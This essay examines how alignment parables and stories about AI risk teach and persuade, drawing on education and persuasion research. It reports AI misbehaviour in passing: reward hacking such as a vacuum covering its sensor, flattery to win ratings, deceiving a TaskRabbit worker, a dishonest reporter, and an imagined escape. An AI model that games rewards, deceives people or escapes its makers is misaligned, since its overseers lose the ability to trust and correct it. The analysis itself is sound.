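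Trninic and colleagues made both changes at once, so nobody can tell which mattered more. With 38 students in each group, the differences in the last three rows are also too small to show that cups are better. But the experiment is good evidence that the original gap came from those particular cups, not from concrete examples in general.

A parable's details should therefore lead readers to the right answer through what they already know. The example of artificial sweetener does this, because most people know from experience that learning why humans evolved a sweet tooth doesn't spoil the taste. The genie and the paperclip factory are more like the full cup, because what readers know about wishes and factories leads them to blame a bad instruction, even if the writer meant to illustrate a failure of inner alignment.

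### Starting with the example and removing the details

In a method called concreteness fading, the teacher starts with a concrete example and replaces its details step by step until only the abstract structure is left. The idea goes back to the psychologist Jerome Bruner in the 1960s.

In 2005 Robert Goldstone and Ji Son taught students a scientific principle with a simulation of ants looking for food. Students could apply the principle best if the ants started out looking like ants and later turned into plain dots. In 2012 Nicole McNeil and Emily Fyfe tried this kind of shift from concrete to abstract, called fading, with Kaminski's mathematics. Eighty undergraduates learned it with concrete pictures, with symbols, or with pictures that gave way to symbols. The third group did best at applying it to new problems, in tests given immediately, a week later and three weeks later.

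The order seems to matter. In experiments with children in 2015, Fyfe, McNeil and Stephanie Borjas found that going from concrete to abstract worked better than the same steps in reverse. Kaminski instead advised using real-world examples only after students had met the abstract principle, according to National Geographic's *When learning maths, abstract symbols work better than real-world examples*. In one of her team's experiments, the British Psychological Society reported, students who got both concrete and abstract material did worse than those who got only abstract material. One difference may be that moving gradually from concrete to abstract shows students how each version turns into the next, so they don't have to find the connection themselves. The Learning Scientists' *Do Concrete Examples Hinder Learning?* described the best order for university mathematics as unsettled.

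Most alignment parables stop at the first step, or jump from there to a moral. A faded explanation of inner alignment might go like this:

1. Developers reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze. The exit is a green door in every training maze, and the program learns to head for green doors.
2. Developers reward a program for finding one thing. A second thing is in the same place in every training case, and the program learns to look for the second thing.
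3. Developers reward a system for achieving goal G. Pursuing goal H would have earned the same reward in every training case, so the rewards alone can't determine which goal the system learns.

The third step would be hard to follow on its own, but by now each letter stands for something familiar. To check whether a reader has understood it, a teacher could describe a robot vacuum cleaner that was rewarded for clean floors in training, where the floor was clean whenever the robot's dust sensor read zero. The reader should be able to say that the robot may have learned to keep the reading at zero, and might do so by covering the sensor. They should also be able to explain why it is a different kind of failure when an assistant flatters customers because its developers rewarded high ratings.

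## Do stories about AI risk change what readers believe?

A reader who can explain what went wrong with the vacuum cleaner understands inner alignment, but may still doubt that such a failure will ever cause a disaster. Another reader may finish a novel afraid of AI but unable to say why. For decades, psychologists have studied how stories change beliefs, mostly with stories about crime, illness and prejudice. Experiments on messages about AI risk are recent, and few have used anything like a story.

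### Getting lost in a story

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". An absorbed reader's attention, feelings and mental images all center on the events of the story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) proposed that such readers argue back less, because facts that contradict the story are less likely to come to mind and because people who are enjoying a story don't want to stop to criticize it.

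In the first of four experiments, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The students who were more absorbed in the story thought stabbings were more common than the others did. They were also somewhat more willing to restrict psychiatric patients' freedom, a view the story implies but doesn't state.

In the second experiment, 69 students read the same story, then went back over it and circled "Pinocchios", passages that seemed false to them. The more absorbed students circled about 4 on average and the less absorbed about 11. This fits the idea that absorbed readers are less critical, but noticing false passages could also keep readers from becoming absorbed. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard circled no more passages than the rest.

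To test whether absorption causes the change in beliefs, the researchers varied how absorbed readers were. They gave students a story about a boy and his dog who are starving on an ice floe and refuse to harm each other. They told some students to look for words too difficult for a fourth grader, which made them less absorbed. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's values, such as loyalty, these students averaged 4.65, compared with 4.86 for those who read normally and 4.50 for students who hadn't read the story. The distracted students also took in slightly less of the plot, but this didn't seem to explain the difference in their beliefs.

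Green and Brock told some students in each experiment that the story was true and others that it was fiction. In one experiment they told a third group that it was a doctor's dream. The label made almost no difference to how absorbed the students were or what they believed afterward. Many forgot it, and the most common mistake was to remember fiction as fact. In the last experiment, students had to confirm that they had understood the label before they began. Only one of the 84 in the fiction group later got the label wrong, and the story still changed that group's beliefs as much as it changed the beliefs of students who were told it was true.

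This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that people absorb ideas from films they know to be invented. It also suggests that calling the story of Sable an illustration, as he and Soares do, won't stop it from influencing what readers expect. However, "Murder at the Mall" was based on a real killing and contains nothing readers would think impossible. Readers have to accept much more in a story about a superintelligence. Even so, Green and Appel's (2024) review of the research lists lower resistance to persuasion as a possible effect of absorption.

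The AI Futures Project's offer of $100 for an error in *AI 2027* is a little like the Pinocchio task, because it gives readers a reason to look for false notes. It probably works best on people who know about it before they start reading.

### How large the effect is

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experimental comparisons involving films, television and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants. Audiences moved toward the story's message by an average of 0.24 standard deviations, compared with people who got no message or an unrelated one. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 59% of it. The effect on beliefs alone was larger, at 0.32 standard deviations.

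The average was also 0.32 in laboratories, where participants had little to do except watch. In field experiments it was only 0.11, and the researchers couldn't rule out a true effect of zero. Effects measured after a delay were nearly as large as immediate ones, but the two figures come from different studies. Almost every study that measured effects at both times found that they faded.

Entertainment not designed to persuade had about the same effect as dramas made to persuade. *The Terminator* may therefore influence opinions about AI as much as a film commissioned by a safety organization.

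These figures compare a story with nothing. A writer choosing between a parable and a plain explanation needs to know how a story compares with another message containing the same information. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 such comparisons. The stories did better by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but the plausible range ran from 0.13 worse to 0.60 better. For beliefs, the estimated advantage was 0.01. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that stories' main strength may be that more people choose to watch them. In that case, a 40-minute video about Sable could be worth making even if it persuades each viewer no better than a lecture, because far fewer people would sit through the lecture.

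Most alignment parables are in print, and Rahmani and colleagues left out printed stories. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.06 between getting a story and being persuaded. The effect was significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found a correlation of 0.17 for beliefs. If half the participants got a story, that equals about a third of a standard deviation, close to Rahmani and colleagues' figure. Braddock and Dillard also got mixed results on whether it matters that a story is fictional, so Green and Brock's finding about labels may not hold everywhere.

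Stories may also be better at getting people to act than at changing their beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another analysis of health messages, links statistics more closely to beliefs and attitudes, and stories more closely to what people intend to do. That may be enough for a clinic that wants patients to come in for a test. But someone who argues that AI systems could learn unintended goals is making a factual claim, and people who act on it without good reason to believe it may well support the wrong remedy.

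### What people do with messages about AI

One session of reading can change some opinions about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterward they took a less favorable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which measure how many times as probable the answers were if opinions had changed as if they hadn't, were about 147,000 for the question about society and 37 for the one about safety testing.

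Some of the change in answers about safety testing may have come from the questions, because they were different before and after the reading and everyone got them in the same order. The question about society was the same both times. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed whether people expected humans to lose control of AI, which is the belief closest to the alignment arguments.

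Hou and colleagues were mainly interested in anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were people. The other 718 participants read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on most of the opinions measured.

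In the story of the two woodcutters, people listen more to the one who reports a loose axe head than to the one who says the axe wants to kill people. The experiment, however, suggests that a few humanlike verbs have little effect by themselves, at least in one sitting. Neither version of its text had a character like Sable, who has wishes and makes plans, so the researchers tested a much milder form of personification than a novelist uses.

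People have also worried that stories about extinction distract the public from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one expert praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, but added that a subject that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily "where the greatest risk lies". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction by showing news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which worried people much more in any case. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that governments and funders could still shift their attention even if the public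 doesn't.

### Experts and a scenario

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to comparing a story with an argument. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people who work on or study AI. Of the 111 who answered, 87 continued past a short reading, which a computer had picked at random from four texts:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarizes the worries about alignment
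- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about the dangers of other technologies
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose as a vivid scenario of the near future
- a *Wired* news article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which doesn't mention extinction

Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The scenario changed their views no more than the news article did. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, though these differences weren't statistically significant either.

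Field suggests that experts hold firm worldviews that a short text won't shift. That may be true, but the survey was too small to show it. With about 22 readers per text, a simple comparison of two texts would probably miss any difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. Field would have needed about 280 readers per text to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect in Rahmani and colleagues' analysis.

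The scenario may not have been much of a story either. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", but others objected to extending a trend line on a graph, which is an argument rather than a story. An excerpt from *AI 2027*, or one of Yudkowsky's parables, would have been a clearer test of a story's effect.

### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes in discussion with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised objections he had collected beforehand. The audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

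Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose only from about 51% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same percentage range both times. The median rose by a full 20-point range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, because a small shift was enough to move it across the boundary between the two.

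People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher probability afterward and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The newcomers may have raised their estimates because they were hearing good arguments for the first time, or because they couldn't yet spot the weak ones. Kestin and Soares didn't ask people to explain the arguments, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

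The study had no control group, such as an audience that heard a skeptic or a talk on another subject. The people who came had chosen an event with an alarming title, and some may have felt the speaker expected a higher number. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so nobody knows whether the talk persuaded them. Soares also had an interest in the result, as the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the study. The results are still useful as a description of one audience, but they can't show how much the talk contributed, let alone the book's parables.

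The audience also became more confident in its estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. The added confidence could equally come from a feeling of having understood, which a good speaker can produce in people who couldn't repeat the argument the next day.

### Close, likely and understood

A story can make a risk feel close without making it seem more likely, and it can have either effect without explaining how the danger would arise. Some of the best evidence that stories make risks feel close comes from experiments about risks other than AI. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story about their own lives in an imagined future.

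The first experiment had 1,007 participants. Some wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut funds for training doctors. Others read an expert-written story about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, and a third group used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. In the second experiment, with 894 participants, the risk was a cyberattack on satellites, and the expert-written story came from a NATO workshop.

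| Advantage of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for action, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for action, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The satellite experiment is the fairer comparison because in the science funding experiment, the expert's story was about a cure, while the closeness questions were about cuts and funding. The effect on closeness was nearly the same in both experiments, so this mismatch probably doesn't explain the effect. The effect on support for action differed much more. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the satellite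 issue.

The closeness questions covered, for example, whether people could imagine how a satellite attack would affect them, but not how probable an attack was. A person could answer that the effects were now easy to imagine and still think an attack very unlikely, and some apparently did. People who criticized the satellite stories most often complained that they were implausible. One called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

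The same detail could help one reader and put off another. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons people gave both for the first story's success and for its failure. Dated scenarios about AI have the same difficulty, since a precise figure helps readers picture the events but also gives them a specific claim to reject.

Some participants became so interested in their own predicament that they forgot about the policy. About one in six of the criticisms in the satellite experiment were that the story described the disruption without explaining how an attack caused it or how better security could prevent it. Readers of a story in which an AI ruins their own week might similarly remember the missed flight and the empty bank account, but not how the system came to have the wrong goal.

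Field's survey shows that people can believe a conclusion about AI risk without knowing the argument for it. About 51% of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in advanced AI, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. At least 14% must therefore have agreed with a conclusion close to the theory's while knowing little or nothing about the theory. They may have reached it by their own reasoning or picked it up from films. It's also unclear whether they would accept the theory's own conclusion, because the theory doesn't require an inner drive.

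Field also found that experts who knew the theory were a little less likely to call the risks overstated, and suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the skepticism. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

An experiment on alignment stories could measure all of this together. One group would read the part of *AI 2027* about Agent-4, another would read the same argument without characters or dates, and a third would read something unrelated. The researchers would then ask:

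- how easily people can picture an AI company losing control of its system
- how likely they think this is, and how likely they think it is to happen as it does in the story
- what could go wrong with the robot vacuum cleaner, and why

Anyone who rated the particular plot as more likely than losing control in general would have broken the conjunction rule. If the story raised people's estimates but they still couldn't answer the question about the vacuum cleaner, it would have changed their beliefs without conveying the argument. The same questions would be worth asking again a month later, because readers might have forgotten the plot and the reasoning at different rates.

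### Officials and investors

Outside the laboratory, showing that a story reached someone is much easier than showing that it changed their mind. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government might ever have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Fear of China also drives the decisions in the scenario, but that fear was common in Washington long before the scenario was written. Nobody had asked Vance the same question before he read it, so the interview shows only that the scenario reached him.

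In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small financial research firm, published a fictional memo dated June 2028. It looks back on a crisis in which AI replaced so many office workers that consumer spending and the stock market collapsed. The firm called it a scenario, not a prediction. Stocks fell on the next trading day, including those of several companies the memo named, and many commentators blamed the memo. Investors also had new tariffs to worry about that day, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the memo caused.

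Even if the memo did cause prices to fall, that wouldn't mean investors thought its story was likely. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $100 without the crisis and $50 with it. An investor who gives the crisis a 4% chance should pay $98 a share. If the memo raises that estimate to 12%, the investor should pay only $94, while still thinking the crisis probably won't happen. Some people may sell without changing their estimate, because they expect other readers to sell. The memo could then lower prices even if nobody believed it, much as a self-fulfilling forecast does.

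### AI models as readers

Developers train AI models on text that includes stories about AI, so researchers have begun to test whether models pick up behavior from them. In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported training a model on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, or getting high scores by cheating. The model became more likely to cheat even though the documents contained no examples of how to do it. Standard further training removed the worst behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained fairly small language models on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects without removing them. The researchers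 used a great many documents generated for the experiment, so the results don't show how much a single novel or scenario affects a leading model.

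## What the cases share and where they differ

The well-known alignment stories differ a good deal in how easily a reader could separate the argument from the plot. Experiments on belief can't show this because they measure a story's effect on the average reader. In the table below, a story makes a checkable claim if an observation, calculation or proof could show that the claim is wrong.

| Case | Intended claim | Common misreading | Can readers find the argument without the story? | Checkable claim? |
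|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | A very intelligent system could have a goal that is worthless to people | Somebody will order an AI to make paperclips | Yes, in Bostrom's 2012 paper | No, it only describes a possibility |
| Outcome Pump | No short wish covers everything people value | AI systems won't understand what people want | Mostly, in the same essay | Yes, by calculation |
| *That Alien Message* | A much faster and better mind could learn a lot from little data and act before its makers noticed | A superintelligence would be fairly sure of general relativity after three frames | The part about data, but not the escape | Yes for the apple, no for the escape |
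| Predict-O-Matic | Rewarding accuracy can reward a machine for steering events | Any good predictor will try to steer events | Yes, as theorems | Yes, by proof |
| Diamond vault | Rewarding answers that people believe may not produce an honest AI | The hard questions all resemble "Is the diamond there?" | Yes, as a theorem | Yes, by proof |
| Sable | A superintelligence made with today's methods would kill everyone | It will happen as it does in the story | Yes, in Part I of the book | Hardly any |
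| *AI 2027* | AI that speeds up AI research could soon lead to a misaligned superintelligence | The authors were confident about 2027 | Yes, in the forecasts published with it | Yes, mostly about the early years |
| TaskRabbit test | A slightly better model might be able to hire and deceive people | GPT-4 thought of the plan and carried it out alone | There is a transcript instead | Yes, against the transcript |
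| Camouflaged tanks | A network may learn the wrong feature of its training photos | This happened to the US Army | Yes | Yes, with other photos |

In many of these misreadings, readers fill a gap in the story. They imagine an order because the short paperclip story doesn't explain the goal, and they credit GPT-4 with the researchers' work because most retellings leave the researchers out. The title *AI 2027* includes a year but no probability.

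Stating the argument separately from the story did little to prevent this. Bostrom's abstract gives the orthogonality thesis in one sentence, without paperclips, but people who have only heard the story haven't read that sentence.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Some people think writers on AI risk should mostly stop using stories and analogies to explain their arguments. Matthew Barnett argued against analogies in general in 2024. He listed ten comparisons for AI, including aliens, octopuses, an engineered virus and Wiener's sorcerer's apprentice, and complained that people keep mistaking them for arguments. In his view, listeners come away with a definite picture of how AI will behave, although nobody has supplied a model that would justify it.

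One of Barnett's examples came from a podcast on which Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear your face off as an adult, however well you raised it. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee example shows misalignment is *possible*, but thought that showing it is likely would require counting all the comparable cases, including those that turned out well.

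*The Perils of Parables*, a blog post about LessWrong's fondness for the form, objects to stories in particular because people who are enjoying a story stop questioning it, which fits the experiments on absorbed readers. It also points out that nearly all possible stories are useless, so a writer can easily pick a bad one. Nearly all possible arguments are useless too, but a reader can look for the faulty step in an argument, whereas a badly chosen story may read as smoothly as a good one.

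The post is less convincing about what should come first. It recommends that readers start from first principles and work things out themselves, instead of starting with a story and working back. The experiments on concreteness fading mostly support starting with concrete examples.

*Too Many Metaphors* responds to a four-hour debate between Yudkowsky and the scientist Stephen Wolfram. It argues that comparisons between AI and the European settlers of America obscured Yudkowsky's main points, and that he should have kept to the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. Other members of the author's research project had used such comparisons as a reason to dismiss Yudkowsky.

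In the comments, the author described trying the plain version on their father, who concluded that it is risky to give powerful tools to people with different values. That was not the danger the author meant. An analogy helped: people who build a highway over an anthill don't hate the ants, they just don't care about them. The author thought analogies work best "when they support a precise concept, not when they replace it".

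Plain language can also be wrong. The post summed up the problem by saying that current "utility functions" don't treat people as valuable. A commenter pointed out that today's AI systems don't have a utility function in the technical sense, meaning a formula that scores every outcome. The author agreed and reworded the sentence. The mistake was probably easier to catch in a plain statement than it would have been in a story about settlers.

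### The case for fables

In 2023 a fiction writer asked LessWrong's users for "AI fables", short stories that could be read around a fire. The writer wanted stories about smaller ideas, such as instrumental convergence, that would help readers reach their own conclusions, rather than propaganda with a message such as "alignment research is great". The writer argued that fiction suits this because it works through details. People tend to imagine an AI as a kind of human, and watching characters deal with an alien mind may help them more than being told that the mind is alien. The writer already knew stories about genies and golems that illustrate outer misalignment and hoped somebody would write one for inner misalignment.

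One reply contained a scene from a serialized novel, in which a singer named Kafana asks several genies for a sausage. Tom, a weak genie, shows her one on a plate. Dick, who is stronger, sends one through her head. His scene could be a lesson about power, or he could simply be spiteful, since he also gives a sarcastic bow. The third genie, Harry, is stronger still and does his best to be helpful. When Kafana asks him for as much human happiness as possible, he shows her cages full of blissful people on drugs. Harry's good intentions are part of the story's argument because they rule out spite as the explanation, which Dick's scene left open.

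Barnett's critics also doubted that anyone could do without analogies. He had included a picture in which AI systems are "born directly into our society" to fill "human-shaped holes". A commenter said that this makes readers think of children, who mostly don't grow up to kill everyone. The commenter thought a hidden comparison was worse than an open one, because with an open one people can at least see which assumptions to attack. Barnett answered that he meant the passage as a picture, not an argument, and he added a warning to make this clearer. Someone else said that his phrase "straightforward extrapolation" was also a metaphor, because it suggests that a straight line needs less defense than a curve.

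Barnett and his critics agree on more than this suggests. He doesn't object to analogies that only explain an idea, and they accept that people misuse analogies. One critic thought it pointless to argue about whether AI is more like an alien or a pet. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and readers don't object that fields lack a string's other properties. The two things only need to be alike in the respect the speaker relies on. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how to check this for thought experiments, and two of their methods work well on alignment stories.

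### Norton takes away the picture

In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that thought experiments are ordinary arguments presented in a picturesque way. Imagining something gives a person no new information about the world, so he thinks whatever a thought experiment teaches must be reasoned out from what people already knew or assumed. He concludes that a written-out argument can replace any good thought experiment and prove just as much, though he admits that the argument may be harder to follow.

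He tests this view on pairs of thought experiments with opposite results. A helicopter's rotor lifts it by pushing air down. If engineers double the rotor's radius and halve its speed, then with suitably shaped blades it moves twice as much air per second at half the speed, so the lift stays the same. If they repeat this forever, they end up with an infinitely large, motionless rotor that holds up the helicopter. But a small motionless rotor gives no lift, and doubling its size doesn't help, so an infinitely large one should give none either.

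Norton holds that when two arguments reach opposite results, at least one must contain a false premise or a bad step, and that progress comes from finding it. Both arguments here assume that whatever is true at every finite size is still true at infinite size. Since they reach opposite results, that assumption isn't safe.

Barnett's dog and chimpanzee are a pair of this kind. The arguments behind them differ in a premise about breeding, because people have bred dogs for many generations to get along with people but have never done this with chimpanzees. So it is more useful to ask whether training works like breeding and upbringing together or like upbringing alone, rather than which animal AI is like. Developers can change a model far more thoroughly than an owner can change a pet, but they choose between versions by the behavior they can observe. Neither animal comparison helps determine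 how much about an AI model that behavior leaves out.

Other philosophers think Norton leaves something out. Galileo is said to have refuted the theory that heavy things fall faster than light ones by imagining a musket ball tied to a cannonball. On that theory, the pair should fall faster than the cannonball alone because it weighs more, but also more slowly because the musket ball should hold the cannonball back. In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), Gendler argues that reasoning about particular imagined objects like these can justify a conclusion that a plain argument from the same information could not. In *Thought Experiments Rethought—and Reperceived* (2004), she adds that a mental image can work a little like an observation, fallible but sometimes reliable enough to be a reason for belief.

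Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, answers that plain arguments have changed people's basic concepts too. Russell's paradox, for example, overturned the naive idea of a set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* mentions a further objection, that someone may need the thought experiment to arrive at the premises. It reports that a different account is now the most popular, in which the story is something like a user's manual for building a mental model, and the person learns by running the model.

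Gendler's view is more plausible for falling balls than for superintelligence. Everyone has seen things fall, so readers draw on a lifetime of experience when they picture two balls tied together. Nobody has that kind of experience of a superintelligence, and a reader's picture of one may well come from a film. So even if Norton is wrong about physics, a reader of alignment stories has good reason to ask for the written-out argument.

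### Dennett turns the knobs

In 1980, the philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either. In *Intuition Pumps* (1996), Dennett says of such cases, "They're not arguments, they're stories." He is still fond of them and thinks they are fine if people use them correctly.

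Dennett recommends testing a thought experiment by following his co-author Douglas Hofstadter's advice to "turn all the knobs", which means changing details that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the conclusion still seems right. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, a LessWrong post that collects Dennett's remarks on the subject, retells what happened when the two men did this to Searle's Chinese room. Searle had written that the man in the room works with "bits of paper". Hofstadter thought this made the program sound far smaller than it would have to be, but he misquoted the phrase as "a few slips", and Searle protested that the change completely misrepresented his argument. Dennett was delighted, and wrote that if such a tiny change could make or break the thought experiment, everyone who relied on it ought to know.

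Dennett also has a rule of thumb that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality, but the rule works badly for alignment stories. The Outcome Pump contains a time machine, yet a reader can work out what it will do. Sable runs on ordinary computer chips, but the reader has to rely on Yudkowsky and Soares to know what it does. The time machine doesn't make the Outcome Pump less useful because it is only a way of selecting outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that people can learn a lot about physics by asking whether stars would have formed if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square.

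### A story that passes and one that fails

The diamond vault passes Norton's test. Without the diamond, the thief and the photograph, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers reward a reporter for giving the answers that the people checking it believe.
2. In every training case, those people are right.
3. So a reporter that passes on what the AI knows earns the same reward as one that works out what people would believe.
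4. Later, something happens that fools the people but not the AI.
5. The two reporters then give different answers.
6. So the rewards alone don't ensure that the developers get the honest reporter.

The vault story also works well when a reader changes its details. Replacing the diamond with computer code and the photograph with a subtle bug, as Friedl and colleagues did, doesn't change the argument. Adding cameras doesn't help if something could fool them all. If the owner opens the vault and looks before every answer, the problem goes away, as it should, because step 4 is no longer true.

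Changing another detail shows that the argument is missing a premise. If the reporter is too simple to work out what people would believe, the dishonest version can't arise, even though the six steps stay the same. The argument therefore also needs the premise that training could produce either an honest or a dishonest reporter. In ARC's report, the breaker's job is to supply that premise.

*That Alien Message* does worse, because its point about data holds without the aliens but its case for the escape doesn't. For the escape to succeed, the simulated people must work out alien physics, an alien must mix the contents of their vials, and the mixture must work. Yudkowsky gives reasons for the first step but mostly just writes that the last one happens.

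The people in the story live about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, but speed alone doesn't explain their success, because chemicals in the aliens' world react at the same rate however fast anybody thinks. Suppose the people had needed a hundred trial batches, one after another, each taking an alien day. They would have waited about 160 million of their own years for each result. The escape would have taken at least a hundred alien days instead of three, even if they had thought a thousand times faster.

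Whether the aliens have time to notice depends heavily on how many experiments the escape takes. This number isn't part of the claim about fast minds. Yudkowsky set it close to zero, but the biologists Clara Collier consulted would set it much higher for bioengineering on Earth.

A defender could reply that the people were playing dumb and could have kept it up for a hundred days, or that they could have simulated the chemistry well enough to skip the trials. Either reply may be right, but the argument then depends on concealment or simulation, so a reader who was convinced by the speed was convinced for the wrong reason.

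The story does show something weaker, which is that the escape is probably possible in the sense Cooper uses in *Thought Experiments*. According to that account, a person who follows an imagined case all the way through without running into a contradiction may conclude that it is possible. But most people who doubt the escape think it is unlikely, not contradictory.

### Working rules

A writer who tells one of these stories should state the claim next to it and say how strong the claim is. "This could happen" and "this will probably happen" need different support, but the same chimpanzee example can illustrate both. A probability should appear next to the event it applies to. Eli Lifland's estimate for Agent-4's kind of goal would have been more useful in *AI 2027*, beside the passage about that goal, than in a podcast the following year.

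It also helps to try the story on someone new to the subject and ask them why it ended as it did. If they say that somebody gave a stupid order, but the writer meant that training had gone wrong, the writer should change the story or add a second one that rules out the misreading. A note can help, but Yudkowsky added his to the Outcome Pump 17 years after publishing the story, when many readers had already made up their minds.

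Writers who invent a step because the plot needs it should say so at that step. One example is the technique that makes Sable smarter, which Scott Alexander objected to. Similarly, writers describing a real incident should include what the humans did. Even a one-sentence version of the TaskRabbit test can include the words "with a researcher working the browser".

Readers can do most of this themselves. They can try to write the argument in a few lines without the characters, and if they fail, they should be slow to change their minds because of the story. They can change one detail at a time and see whether the ending still follows. If it depends on a detail the claim doesn't mention, such as the number of experiments, that detail is usually the thing to argue about. They can also look for an equally good story with the opposite ending and identify the premise that differs.

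A story that fails these tests may still illustrate a true claim, so the next step is to look for a better case. Thomas Dietterich's insect photographs are a better case than the camouflaged tanks, for example.
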